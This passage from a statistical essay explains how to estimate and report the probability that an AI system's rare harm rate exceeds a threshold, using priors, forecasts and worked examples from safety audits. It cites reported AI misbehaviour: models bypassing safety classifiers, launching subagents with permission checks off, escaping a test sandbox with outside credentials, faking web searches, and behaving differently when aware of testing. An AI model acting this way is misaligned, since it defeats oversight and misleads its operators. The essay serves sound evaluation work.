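where L = A/D is the *loss ratio*. Deployment is justified when the posterior odds of excessive risk are below the inverse of the loss ratio. A limit of 5% on the exceedance probability therefore implies a loss ratio of 19, and a limit of 1% implies 99.

Under the uniform prior, 1,000 clean tests justify deployment only if the loss ratio is below 1.7. The limit rises to 5.4 under the Jeffreys prior and to 32 under the prior fitted to ten earlier versions. Someone who considers a mistaken deployment 20 times as bad as an unnecessary delay would deploy under the fitted prior but not under either default prior, so the choice of prior deserves as much scrutiny as the losses.

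*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* applies the rule to its two-rate comparison. With a loss ratio of 100 and even prior odds, a clean record must have a likelihood ratio of 0.01 or less, which takes 9,204 tests for rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. The uniform prior requires 4,612 tests for the same loss ratio and a threshold of 0.1%. The two-rate version needs more tests because it must distinguish the threshold from a rate half as high.

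The rule covers only two options, deploying and holding back. When the odds are close to 1/L, a limited release or more testing may be better than either.

### How far above the threshold?

The loss-ratio rule assigns the same loss A to every system over its limit, and the exceedance probability doesn't distinguish among them either. If the limit is 0.1%, a system with a harm rate of 0.11% counts the same as one with a rate of 50%. Littlewood and Wright warn that people tend to treat 99% confidence that a rate is below 0.1% as if they knew the rate was about 0.1%. The remaining 1% of probability could lie at any rate from 0.1% to 100%. If it all lay at 100%, the expected harm rate would be at least 1%, ten times the limit.

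The expected harm rate should therefore appear beside the exceedance probability. The table gives both for 1,000 tests with no observed harm. Its last row is for the second of the two laboratories described earlier, where 99 in 100 systems have a harm rate of 0.5% and the rest have 0.01%.

| Prior | Exceedance probability | Expected rate | Expected rate if above 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.37 | 0.10% | 0.20% |
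| Jeffreys | 0.16 | 0.05% | 0.18% |
| Fitted to ten earlier versions | 0.03 | 0.03% | 0.13% |
| Second laboratory | 0.42 | 0.22% | 0.50% |

The uniform prior and the second laboratory have similar exceedance probabilities, but the expected rate at the laboratory is more than twice as high. In a million uses, we would expect about 2,200 harms at the laboratory, compared with about 1,000 under the uniform prior.

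If every harm costs about the same, the expected loss depends only on the expected rate and the number of uses. An upper limit would be the wrong figure to put into this calculation, as Winkler and his coauthors showed with their newborn-screening example. Rahrouh (2005), in *Bayesian Zero-Failure Reliability Demonstration*, uses this approach to choose the number of tests, by minimizing the combined cost of testing and of later failures. In a simple version with the uniform prior, n clean tests leave an expected rate of 1/(n + 2). If a test costs c, a harm costs h and there will be m uses, the total expected cost is

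c·n + h·m/(n + 2)

which is lowest when n + 2 = √(h·m/c). For a million uses, $1,000 per harm and $1 per test, the best number is about 31,600. The Jeffreys prior gives about 22,400.

This number grows with the planned use of the system, unlike a fixed target for the exceedance probability. But the calculation assumes that every test will be completed without harm. A system with a harm rate of 0.01% would have only a 4% chance of completing 31,600 tests that way, so a developer also needs a plan for what to do if a test produces harm.

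### Forecasting harm in the next m uses

People who run a system often care more about how many incidents will occur next month than about its harm rate p. The *predictive probability* of a future count is the probability of that count given p, averaged over the uncertainty about p.

For a known rate, the chance of no harm in m uses is (1 − p)ᵐ. After n clean tests, the posterior density under the uniform prior is (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ. Multiplying the two and integrating over p from 0 to 1 gives

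P(no harm in m uses) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

In the running example with m = 10,000, the chance of no harm is 1,001/11,001, or 0.09, so the chance of at least one harm is 0.91. Under the Jeffreys prior, the chance of no harm is close to √(n/(n + m)), or 0.30, so the chance of at least one harm is 0.70.

| Uses | No event, uniform | No event, Jeffreys | No event, fitted prior | One event, uniform |
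|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| 100,000 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.9999 |

The fitted prior gives a lower chance of harm in 1,000 uses than the Jeffreys prior does, but a higher chance in 10,000 uses. The Jeffreys prior puts more weight on extremely low rates, at which even a long deployment could pass without harm.

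A forecaster who skips the averaging and treats the rate as exactly 1 in 1,002, its expected value under the uniform prior, would put the chance of harm in 10,000 uses at 0.99995. That is far too confident, because the rate could well be 1 in 10,000 or lower, in which case the system might cause no harm in those uses.

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) uses the same kind of formula to show that, after a period without failure, someone with no prior knowledge can give only even odds that an equally long failure-free period will follow. For even odds of a billion hours without failure, they would need to have seen a billion already. A developer who wants a 95% chance of no harm in the next 10,000 uses needs about 190,000 clean tests under the uniform prior. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that extreme reliability claims require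 very strong prior beliefs, which engineers can seldom justify for complex software. The even odds depend on their choice of prior (the Jeffreys prior would give 71%), but no default prior can make up for having several orders of magnitude too little testing.

### Three is not a safe ceiling

After 1,000 tests with no harmful events, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of about 3 in 1,000 for the harm rate. Tuyl and colleagues point out that this limit applies to the expected number of events in future tests, not the actual number. Some people have wrongly concluded that another 1,000 tests will produce at most three events. If the rate is 3 in 1,000, the next 1,000 tests have a 35% chance of producing more than three.

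Under the uniform prior, the predictive probability of k events in a second test of the same size is close to (½)ᵏ⁺¹. The chance of at most three events is therefore 1 − 1/16, or 93.75%, and the chance of at most four is 96.9%. Because four is the smallest number that reaches 95%, Tuyl and colleagues suggest a Rule of Four for the number of events in a repeat of the test.

The correction matters most when the future period is short. For 100 future uses, scaling the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3 events, which is not a possible count, while the 95% predictive limit is one event. For 10,000 uses, the scaled rule gives 30 events and the predictive limit is 31, because chance variation in the count matters less over the longer period than uncertainty about the rate.

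### Incidents per month

For incidents that arrive over time, the Poisson model and a gamma prior produce a similar forecast. If the posterior for the monthly rate is a gamma distribution with shape A and rate B, the probability of y incidents in the next c months is

P(y) = [Γ(A + y)/(Γ(A)·y!)] · [B/(B + c)]ᴬ · [c/(B + c)]ʸ

This is the negative binomial distribution. *Hierarchical Empirical-Bayes Forecasting of Sparse Counts with Exposure* (2026) derives it for forecasts of airline demand, with c as a multiplier for exposure. If next month has twice as much use as the average past month, c is 2.

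Suppose a service had two incidents in 12 months. A flat prior for the monthly rate gives A = 3 and B = 12. The forecast for the next 12 months at the same level of use has a mean of 3 incidents and a variance of 6, twice that of a Poisson distribution with the same mean. The chance of a month without an incident is (12/13)³, or 79%. If use doubles, that chance falls to 63%.

The rate may also change for reasons unrelated to the amount of use, such as a new version or a new kind of attack. The airline paper allows for this by multiplying the rate by a random factor with a mean of 1. If that factor has a variance of ½ and applies to the whole year, the variance of the yearly forecast rises from 6 to 12. The forecast's mean stays at 3, but years with few incidents and years with very many both become more likely.

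A constant rate can fit real incident counts well. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* counted 75 news-reported incidents with self-driving cars in 128 months, an average of 0.59 per month. A Poisson model with that average predicts that 56% of months will have none, and the actual share was 57%. This comparison tests only the share of months with no reported incidents, and the data count reports rather than accidents.

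The reports also arrived an average of 170 days late. A service with no recorded incidents in the past 12 months may therefore have only about six and a half months of usable records. If every report arrived 170 days late, the chance of an incident in the next 12 months, under the flat prior, would be 65% instead of 50%.

### Scoring forecasts when nobody sees the true rate

Nobody can directly check an exceedance probability of 0.37 for one system, because the true harm rate is not observed. But the posterior behind it also gives a forecast of future incident counts, which can be observed. The *log score* penalizes a forecast by −ln P(y), where P(y) is the probability the forecast gave to the count y that occurred. It is *strictly proper*, meaning that a forecaster minimizes the expected penalty only by stating the distribution they actually believe. *Weighted-Average Least Squares for Negative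 Binomial Regression* (2024) uses the log score and two other strictly proper scores for counts because they reward forecasts for being both accurate and precise.

After 1,000 tests with no harms, a forecast for 10,000 uses can treat the harm rate as exactly 1 in 1,002 or average over the posterior from a uniform prior. The expected number of harms is about ten either way.

| Harms that occur | Penalty for the single rate | Penalty for the full forecast |
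|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| 30 | 15.6 | 5.3 |

The single rate wins narrowly if the count is close to ten and loses heavily otherwise.

If two forecasters each name one rate, their penalties differ by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio discussed above. After 1,000 uses without harm, the penalty for a forecast of 0.05% is only 0.5 lower than the penalty for a forecast of 0.1%. Telling good forecasters of rare harm from bad ones therefore takes as much data as telling the rates apart.

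Williams and colleagues scored real forecasts in this way. To predict how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 would misbehave in ChatGPT, they took conversations with earlier models and had GPT-5.4 write the next response. In April 2026, after the model's release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes, they fixed their final forecasts for 20 categories of misbehavior. Each forecast was the Jeffreys posterior mean, (k + ½)/(n + 1), because the log score gives an infinite penalty if a case occurs after a forecast of zero.

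On average, the forecasts scored no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. But they were closer to the outcome than that assumption in eight of the 11 categories whose rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the observed rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real service, which a binomial interval would not account for.

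The log score is less useful for rare harms because common categories dominate it. The forecast for extremist content was too low by a factor of 3.5 (1.3 against 4.6 per 100,000), and the forecast for harassment was too low by a factor of 1.7 (36.5 against 63.4), but the extremism error added only about a third as much to the penalty as the harassment error. Williams and colleagues care more about such ratios and report them separately. The penalty that Parulekar and Liu designed for rare probabilities treats ratios more evenly, but it requires the true rate. In this study, the same automated graders judged both the simulated and the real responses, so a forecast could score well even if the graders missed the same harms in both.

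A forecaster with many past forecasts can also check *calibration*, which is whether events happen as often as the forecasts imply. The usual method finds where each outcome falls in its forecast distribution, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. If the forecasts are calibrated and the quantity is continuous, these positions should be evenly spread. This doesn't hold for counts, because many outcomes share the same value, so *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) describes a randomized version. If a forecast gave a 91% chance of no events and none occurred, the method draws a random position between 0 and 0.91. A histogram of positions drawn this way should be flat for calibrated forecasts. When harms are rare, nearly every position is drawn from a similarly wide range, so it takes many forecasts to detect poor calibration.

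Large, well-monitored deployments allow a more direct check of these forecasts. A system's harm rate is almost certainly above 0.1% if it causes 150 harms in 100,000 uses, and almost certainly below 0.1% if it causes 60. A developer who had given each of 100 such systems a 5% probability of exceeding that threshold could then count how many did. About five would be consistent with the forecasts, while 20 would mean that the priors or the tests had been too favorable.

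## How to report an exceedance probability

Every calculation so far has started from the number of harmful events and the number of tests. If a report omits either number, its readers can't do these calculations.

### What developers publish

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* includes a preliminary review of nine documents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published about their models between 2023 and May 2025. Only one result in the nine documents gave an exact numerator and denominator for a harm rate. None of the documents described how strongly the tests depended on each other.

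Newer documents contain more margins of error, but these tend to disappear when the rate is zero. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, most rates in the safety tables have a margin, but rates of exactly 0% and 100% have none. Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.90% of harmful requests involving child safety, "± 0.15%", a range that extends past 100%. Wald intervals have both faults.

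The child-safety table omits the number of prompts and doesn't define the "±". If it is a 95% Wald margin, Fable 5.1's result implies about 1,700 prompts, while an older model's 99.95% ± 0.05% implies about 7,700. For a third model, which scored 100%, the upper limit on the harm rate would be 0.18% with 1,700 prompts and 0.04% with 7,700, and a reader can't tell which limit is closer to the correct one.

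Anthropic also reports that in "fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions", the model worked around safety classifiers or started subagents with permission checks disabled. The card's summary gives no counts, and either 9 cases in 100,000 completions or 9,000 in 100 million would fit that description. Under a uniform prior, the probability that the true rate exceeds 0.01% is 0.46 for the first and practically zero for the second.

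A table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists several rates of 0.0% for misaligned outcomes in simulated office work but doesn't give the number of tests. A rate of 0.0% could mean no events or, after rounding, one event in more than 2,000 tests. Astra's rate of service disruption was 0.0% without a policy that tells it when to ask for approval, and 0.3% with the policy. If the 0.3% is a single event, it came from roughly 290 to 400 tests, and the apparent increase may be chance. Astra's apparent improvement over the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, is also uncertain, because Sol's rate without the policy was 0.8%, and a model with that rate would have a 9% chance of causing no disruption in 300 tests.

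Relative figures have the same weakness. OpenAI reports that Astra received approximately 53% fewer flags for serious misbehavior than Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. That could mean a drop from 17 flags to 8 or from 1,700 to 800. If the two models were equally prone to misbehave and the flags were independent, chance alone would produce a split at least as favorable to Astra as 17 to 8 about 5% of the time, but practically never one as favorable as 1,700 to 800.

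The card is better at qualifying its results in words. In one test, Astra could have cheated on very hard hacking problems by attacking planted targets, but it never did. OpenAI warns that this "does not establish that Astra would respect every authorization boundary". If the card also gave the number of attempts, readers could calculate an upper limit on how often Astra would attack such targets.

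Missing counts matter less when the outcome is common. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. A model could solve most of them only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the 1,800-plus scenarios, or about 56, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 2.4% to 4.0%. Another model, Opus 5.5, had a rate of 3.3%, well inside that interval.

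One external test in Anthropic's card shows that a complete count takes little space. The security company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker on 100 harmful queries and 100 dual-use ones, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. The attacker extracted useful information for two of the dual-use queries and none of the harmful ones. From 0 in 100, a reader can calculate a one-sided 95% upper limit of 3.0% on the rate for harmful queries. The probability that this rate exceeds 1% is 0.36 under a uniform prior and 0.16 under a Jeffreys prior.

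Another company, 10a Labs, ran more than 6,700 prompts without obtaining anything an attacker could use as a weapon. If every prompt was an independent attempt, the upper limit is 0.045%. But the prompts may not have been independent, because some were manual and human testers usually build on earlier replies. If the prompts formed 100 separate campaigns, the limit would be 3.0% again, and it would apply to campaigns instead of prompts.

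### What a report needs

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* proposes a 22-field template for developers to fill in for each model and each category of harm. It covers the count, the unit of test, clustering, the interval and the strongest claim that the result supports. Developers already hold the counts. The paper argues that they hold the rest of the data too, but two fields require separate experiments to measure how often the attack procedure succeeds against a system known to have the flaw and how often it succeeds against an acceptable one. The template also has no field for the grader's error rates or for a full prior, both of which are needed to calculate an exceedance probability.

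The table below is a shorter list for that purpose. Its middle column fills in the running example with invented details, including a grader that catches 80% of harmful outputs.

| Item | Example entry | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A reply with working instructions for a listed weapon | Check whether two reports count the same thing |
| System tested | Model version, system prompt and safeguards | Check whether it matches the system in use |
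| Unit of test | One conversation | Convert the rate to messages, tasks or users |
| k and n | 0 of 1,000, with no tests excluded | Recompute any interval or exceedance probability |
| Clustering | 1,000 different prompts, one reply each | Estimate the effective sample size |
| Source of inputs | Random sample of last month's conversations | Judge whether the result applies to real use |
| Threshold and date | 0.1%, set before testing | Rule out a limit chosen to fit the result |
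| Stopping rule | Fixed at 1,000 tests | Check the confidence level |
| Grader errors | Catches 80% of harmful outputs; people recheck every flag | Redo the correction with another sensitivity |
| Interval | One-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson, 0 to 0.37% after correction | Compare it with limits from other tests |
| Prior and exceedance probability | Uniform 0.45, Jeffreys 0.21, after correction | See how much the prior matters, or use another |

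With a perfect grader, the last two rows would show the familiar 0.30%, 0.37 and 0.16.

**The system tested** can matter more than any statistical choice. On Anthropic's single-turn harmful requests, Fable 5.1 gave a harmful response 5.3% of the time without a system prompt (the standing instructions a product gives its model) and 0.5% of the time on Anthropic's chat site, which has one.

The unit being tested can change a rate just as much. OpenAI reports that in a benchmark of hidden malicious instructions, attackers succeeded against Astra in 8.5% of scenarios when they had 15 attempts at each. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the rate per attempt would be about 0.6%. A behavior that appears in 0.01% of completions could affect up to 1% of tasks if each task takes 100 completions.

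**Results for each prompt** show whether failures are concentrated. Suppose two systems each fail 10 times in 1,000 tests, made up of 100 prompts with ten replies each. One system fails every time on a single prompt, and the other fails once on each of ten prompts. Their failure rates are identical, but the first system has a specific fault for its developer to look for, and its ten failures carry about as much information as one. NIST's draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026), suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for each test item as well as totals, as Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes. The Princeton researchers, who ran every task five times in their own study, want reports to include the variation between runs too. They also ask for the worst outcomes and the spread of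 severity, because a wrongly formatted answer and a deleted database each count as one failure.

A report should state **the source of inputs**, along with any evidence that the model recognized the test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an automated audit of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, an analysis of the model's internal activity suggested that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice. The figure for the three comparison models was 32% to 36%. cheema objects that the developer offers little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

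A report can at least show how much its results depend on those transcripts. If 430 of the 1,000 clean tests in the running example showed such awareness, the other 570 would give an upper limit of 0.52% and an exceedance probability of 0.56 under the uniform prior, up from 0.37. This check is rough because the situations a model takes for real may differ from the rest in other ways.

### Four violations in 205 conversations

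A public audit of Claude Sonnet 4.6 provides enough detail for a full calculation. The auditors divided Anthropic's constitution, a document on how Claude should behave, into 205 testable rules. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote scenarios designed to make Sonnet break those rules and played the user for up to 30 turns. An automated judge flagged 20 of the 205 transcripts, and Claude then reviewed them and confirmed 4 as violations.

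The observed rate is 4/205, or 1.95%, which the audit gives as 1.9% in one place and 2.0% in another. Publishing the count makes this harmless, because readers can calculate the rate themselves. The count also helps with a larger discrepancy in the same audit, which gives three violation rates for GPT-5.2 against OpenAI's own rules: 3.6%, 2.5% and 1.5%. The table of counts lists 7 violations in 197 transcripts for the main version tested, which matches only the 3.6% figure.

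For Sonnet, the uniform prior gives a Beta(5, 202) posterior. Its probability above 1% equals the chance of at most four events in 206 tests at a rate of 1%, which a spreadsheet computes as BINOM.DIST(4, 206, 0.01, TRUE). The Jeffreys prior gives Beta(4.5, 201.5), and the formula is 1 − BETA.DIST(0.01, 4.5, 201.5, TRUE). The results for two illustrative thresholds are:

| Threshold | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior |
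|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| 5% | 0.02 | 0.01 |

With four events, the prior matters little, unlike in a test with none, but grading matters much more. A different auditing method found violations of some rules that this one missed, so the count is probably too low. If the audit found only half of the violations, the probability that the rate exceeds 5% would be 0.41 under the uniform prior instead of 0.02. If the reviewer was wrong to dismiss the other 16 flags, that probability would be above 0.99. The reviewer came from the same family of models as the system being tested, so having a human check the 20 flagged transcripts would be more useful than running many more conversations.

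A report of the result could read:

> Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 205 adversarial conversations to test rules from Anthropic's constitution. Claude Sonnet 4.6 committed confirmed violations in 4 of them (2.0%; two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval 0.5% to 4.9%). If the conversations are independent and the grading is correct, the probability that the violation rate in such conversations exceeds 1% is 94% under a uniform prior and 91% under a Jeffreys prior. The probability that it exceeds 5% is 2% under the uniform prior and 1% under the Jeffreys prior. Both thresholds are illustrative and were chosen after the result was known. These figures do not estimate the violation rate in ordinary use.

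The last sentence is necessary because a model generated the scenarios to provoke violations. Most users don't try to provoke them, which suggests a lower rate in ordinary use. The audit also gave rules roughly equal weight, but some rules come up constantly in real conversations and others almost never. For example, four of the seven confirmed violations by a related model, Opus 4.6, involved denying that it was an AI when a company's instructions gave it a human identity. How often this happens in practice depends on how many companies give such instructions.

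But the rate in ordinary use may not be lower. Under the other auditing method, most of Sonnet 4.6's violations were invented facts, citations or calculations, which ordinary questions can produce without an adversary. The 2% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit for real use. It is more useful for comparing models under the same audit. An older model, Sonnet 4, had 30 violations in 200 transcripts, and the difference is too large to be due to chance.

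### How readers misread these statements

Even a complete report can mislead readers who misunderstand its terms. In *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues (2014) described an imaginary experiment with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 0.4 to 120 researchers and 442 students in psychology. The participants judged six statements about it, including one that the true mean had a 95% probability of lying in that range. All six were false, but both groups accepted more than three on average. The researchers hardly did better than the students, who had no training in statistical inference. Critics have replied that some of the statements are true under another reasonable reading, so the experiment may overstate the confusion.

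Many readers will treat an upper limit as a probability statement, whether or not the author intended one. Reporting the exceedance probability and its prior alongside the limit gives those readers the figure they think they already have.

Replacing numbers with words makes misreading more likely. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines its terms as probability ranges, so "very unlikely" means a probability below 10%. Budescu, Por and colleagues tested such terms on 25 samples of people in 24 countries and 17 languages (*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, 2014). Readers took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical range beside each term brought their interpretations closer to the definitions.

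AI developers often describe risk with words such as "low" without publishing the range of probabilities they mean. In 2026, Anthropic changed its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned models to "low rather than very low", so readers know that the assessed risk rose but not by how much.

Small probabilities cause a different problem, because many people struggle to convert them from frequencies to percentages. *The Role of Numeracy in Understanding the Benefit of Screening Mammography* (Schwartz, Woloshin and colleagues, 1997) describes a survey of female veterans in New England. One question asked what percentage of sweepstakes tickets would win a car if the chance of winning was 1 in 1,000. Only about one in five respondents gave the right answer, 0.1%. The threshold in the running example is also 0.1%, so a report for the public should print it as "0.1% (1 in 1,000)". The report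 should also use the same denominator throughout, because "3 in 1,000" is easier to compare with "1 in 1,000" than "1 in 333" is.

### Wording a clean result

The table assesses some ways to describe a test with no harmful outputs in 1,000 conversations.

| Wording | Problem |
|---|---|
| "No harmful outputs were observed." | True, but it would be equally true after ten conversations. |
| "The harm rate was 0.0%." | Readers may take the observed share for the true rate. |
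| "The system is 95% certain to be safe." | The 95% describes the method, and "safe" has no threshold. |
| "There is at most a 0.3% chance that the system is unsafe." | The 0.3% is a limit on the harm rate, not the probability of exceeding a threshold. |
| "We found no evidence that the system exceeds its limit." | A test of ten conversations would probably find none either. |
| "With 95% confidence, the harm rate is below 0.3%." | Correct, but it leaves out the threshold of 0.1%, which the result does not meet. |

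"95% certain to be safe" is the most misleading of these. If "safe" means a harm rate of at most 0.1%, the probability of being safe is 63% under the uniform prior and 84% under the Jeffreys prior.

A better version, which assumes a grader that misses nothing, would be:

> None of 1,000 conversations drawn at random from last month's use produced a harmful output as defined in the test plan. The one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the harm rate is 0.3% (3 in 1,000), so the test does not show that the system meets the limit of 0.1% (1 in 1,000) we set before testing. The probability that the harm rate is above 0.1% is 37% under a uniform prior and 16% under a Jeffreys prior. These figures assume independent conversations and perfect grading.

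If one conversation had produced harm, the same wording would apply, with a count of 1, an upper limit of 0.5% and probabilities of 74% and 57%. An author shortening the paragraph for a press release should keep the number of tests and the sentence about the limit.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* offers a "claims ladder" that matches each possible claim to the number of clean tests it requires. For a harm rate of 0.1%, any number of clean tests can support an upper limit, but claiming that the result halves the odds of that rate relative to a rate half as high requires 1,386. A thousand clean tests therefore support only the upper limit.

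### A bounded claim

*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) gives an example of a limited claim with terms fixed in advance. The paper tests a tool that looks for faults in the parts of a simulated decision-making system, including how often the tool consistently reports a fault in a part that has none. Zhu and Chang set a tolerance of 20% for this rate before the formal test. They found no false reports in 20 parts, which gave a one-sided exact 95% upper limit of 13.9%, so the tool met the tolerance.

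A single false report would have raised the upper limit to about 22%, so the tool could easily have failed. Under a uniform prior, the probability that the false-report rate exceeds 20% is 0.9%, but the probability that it exceeds 5% is 34%. The paper rules out reading the result as a guarantee of a 5% false-alarm rate. Its results table lists such "forbidden inferences" in a column beside the permitted conclusions. A safety report could copy this column, with entries such as "not a limit on the harm rate in other languages".

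They counted the simulation's 20 parts rather than its 3.456 million episodes, because episodes from the same part are not independent. A finer count, 0 in 54, would have made the result look stronger by giving an upper limit of 5.4%, but they present it only as a description.

Zhu and Chang list the four of the system's 24 parts that produced too little data to test as untested, instead of counting them as successes. An AI developer can do the same with conversations that crash or that the grader can't classify. These conversations may be more likely than the rest to contain harm.

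The protocol has weaknesses as a model for safety reports. It labels a successful result "SAFETY CONFIRMED", which is far broader than the finding and will mislead anyone who sees it without the definition. The 20 parts belong to one system, so their results may depend on each other. The 20% tolerance suits a diagnostic tool in a simulation but is too high for a severe harm.

### One number, a range or a curve

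A single exceedance probability is easy to compare with a decision rule, such as the limit implied by the loss ratio. If the threshold and prior were fixed before the test, it also prevents the author from choosing the most convenient figure afterwards. But it doesn't show how much the result depends on the prior. A reader given only the 37% from the running example would not know that an equally common prior gives 16%.

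Giving both numbers solves this, but readers may then take 16% and 37% as the lowest and highest possible values. Each figure is the probability under one particular prior, and both laboratories in the earlier example had probabilities outside that range. A report should therefore name the prior beside each figure and avoid writing "between 16% and 37%".

Exceedance probabilities calculated under the Jeffreys and uniform priors can lead to opposite decisions about the same system, because it needs fewer clean tests to pass under the Jeffreys prior. The test plan therefore has to specify which prior will be used to decide whether the system passes.

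A curve shows the exceedance probability at every threshold. The table gives five points on the curves for the running example.

| Threshold | No event, uniform | No event, Jeffreys | One event, uniform | One event, Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| 0.1% | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| 0.2% | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| 0.3% | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 0.5% | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

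The curve is useful to people whose threshold differs from the developer's. A hospital that buys the system may need a rate below 0.05%, and an insurer may care only about rates above 0.5%. The curve also shows how quickly the probability falls above the developer's threshold, which a single number can't show. But a developer can find a reassuring number on the curve for any system. If the system fails at the 0.1% threshold, the developer can still point to the 1% probability that its rate exceeds 0.5%.

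A report should first give the exceedance probability for the threshold and prior named in the test plan, with the result under a second prior next to it, and leave the curve for a table or an appendix. The sentence that gives the first figure should also include the number of harms observed and the number of tests, because readers can use them to reproduce the whole curve.
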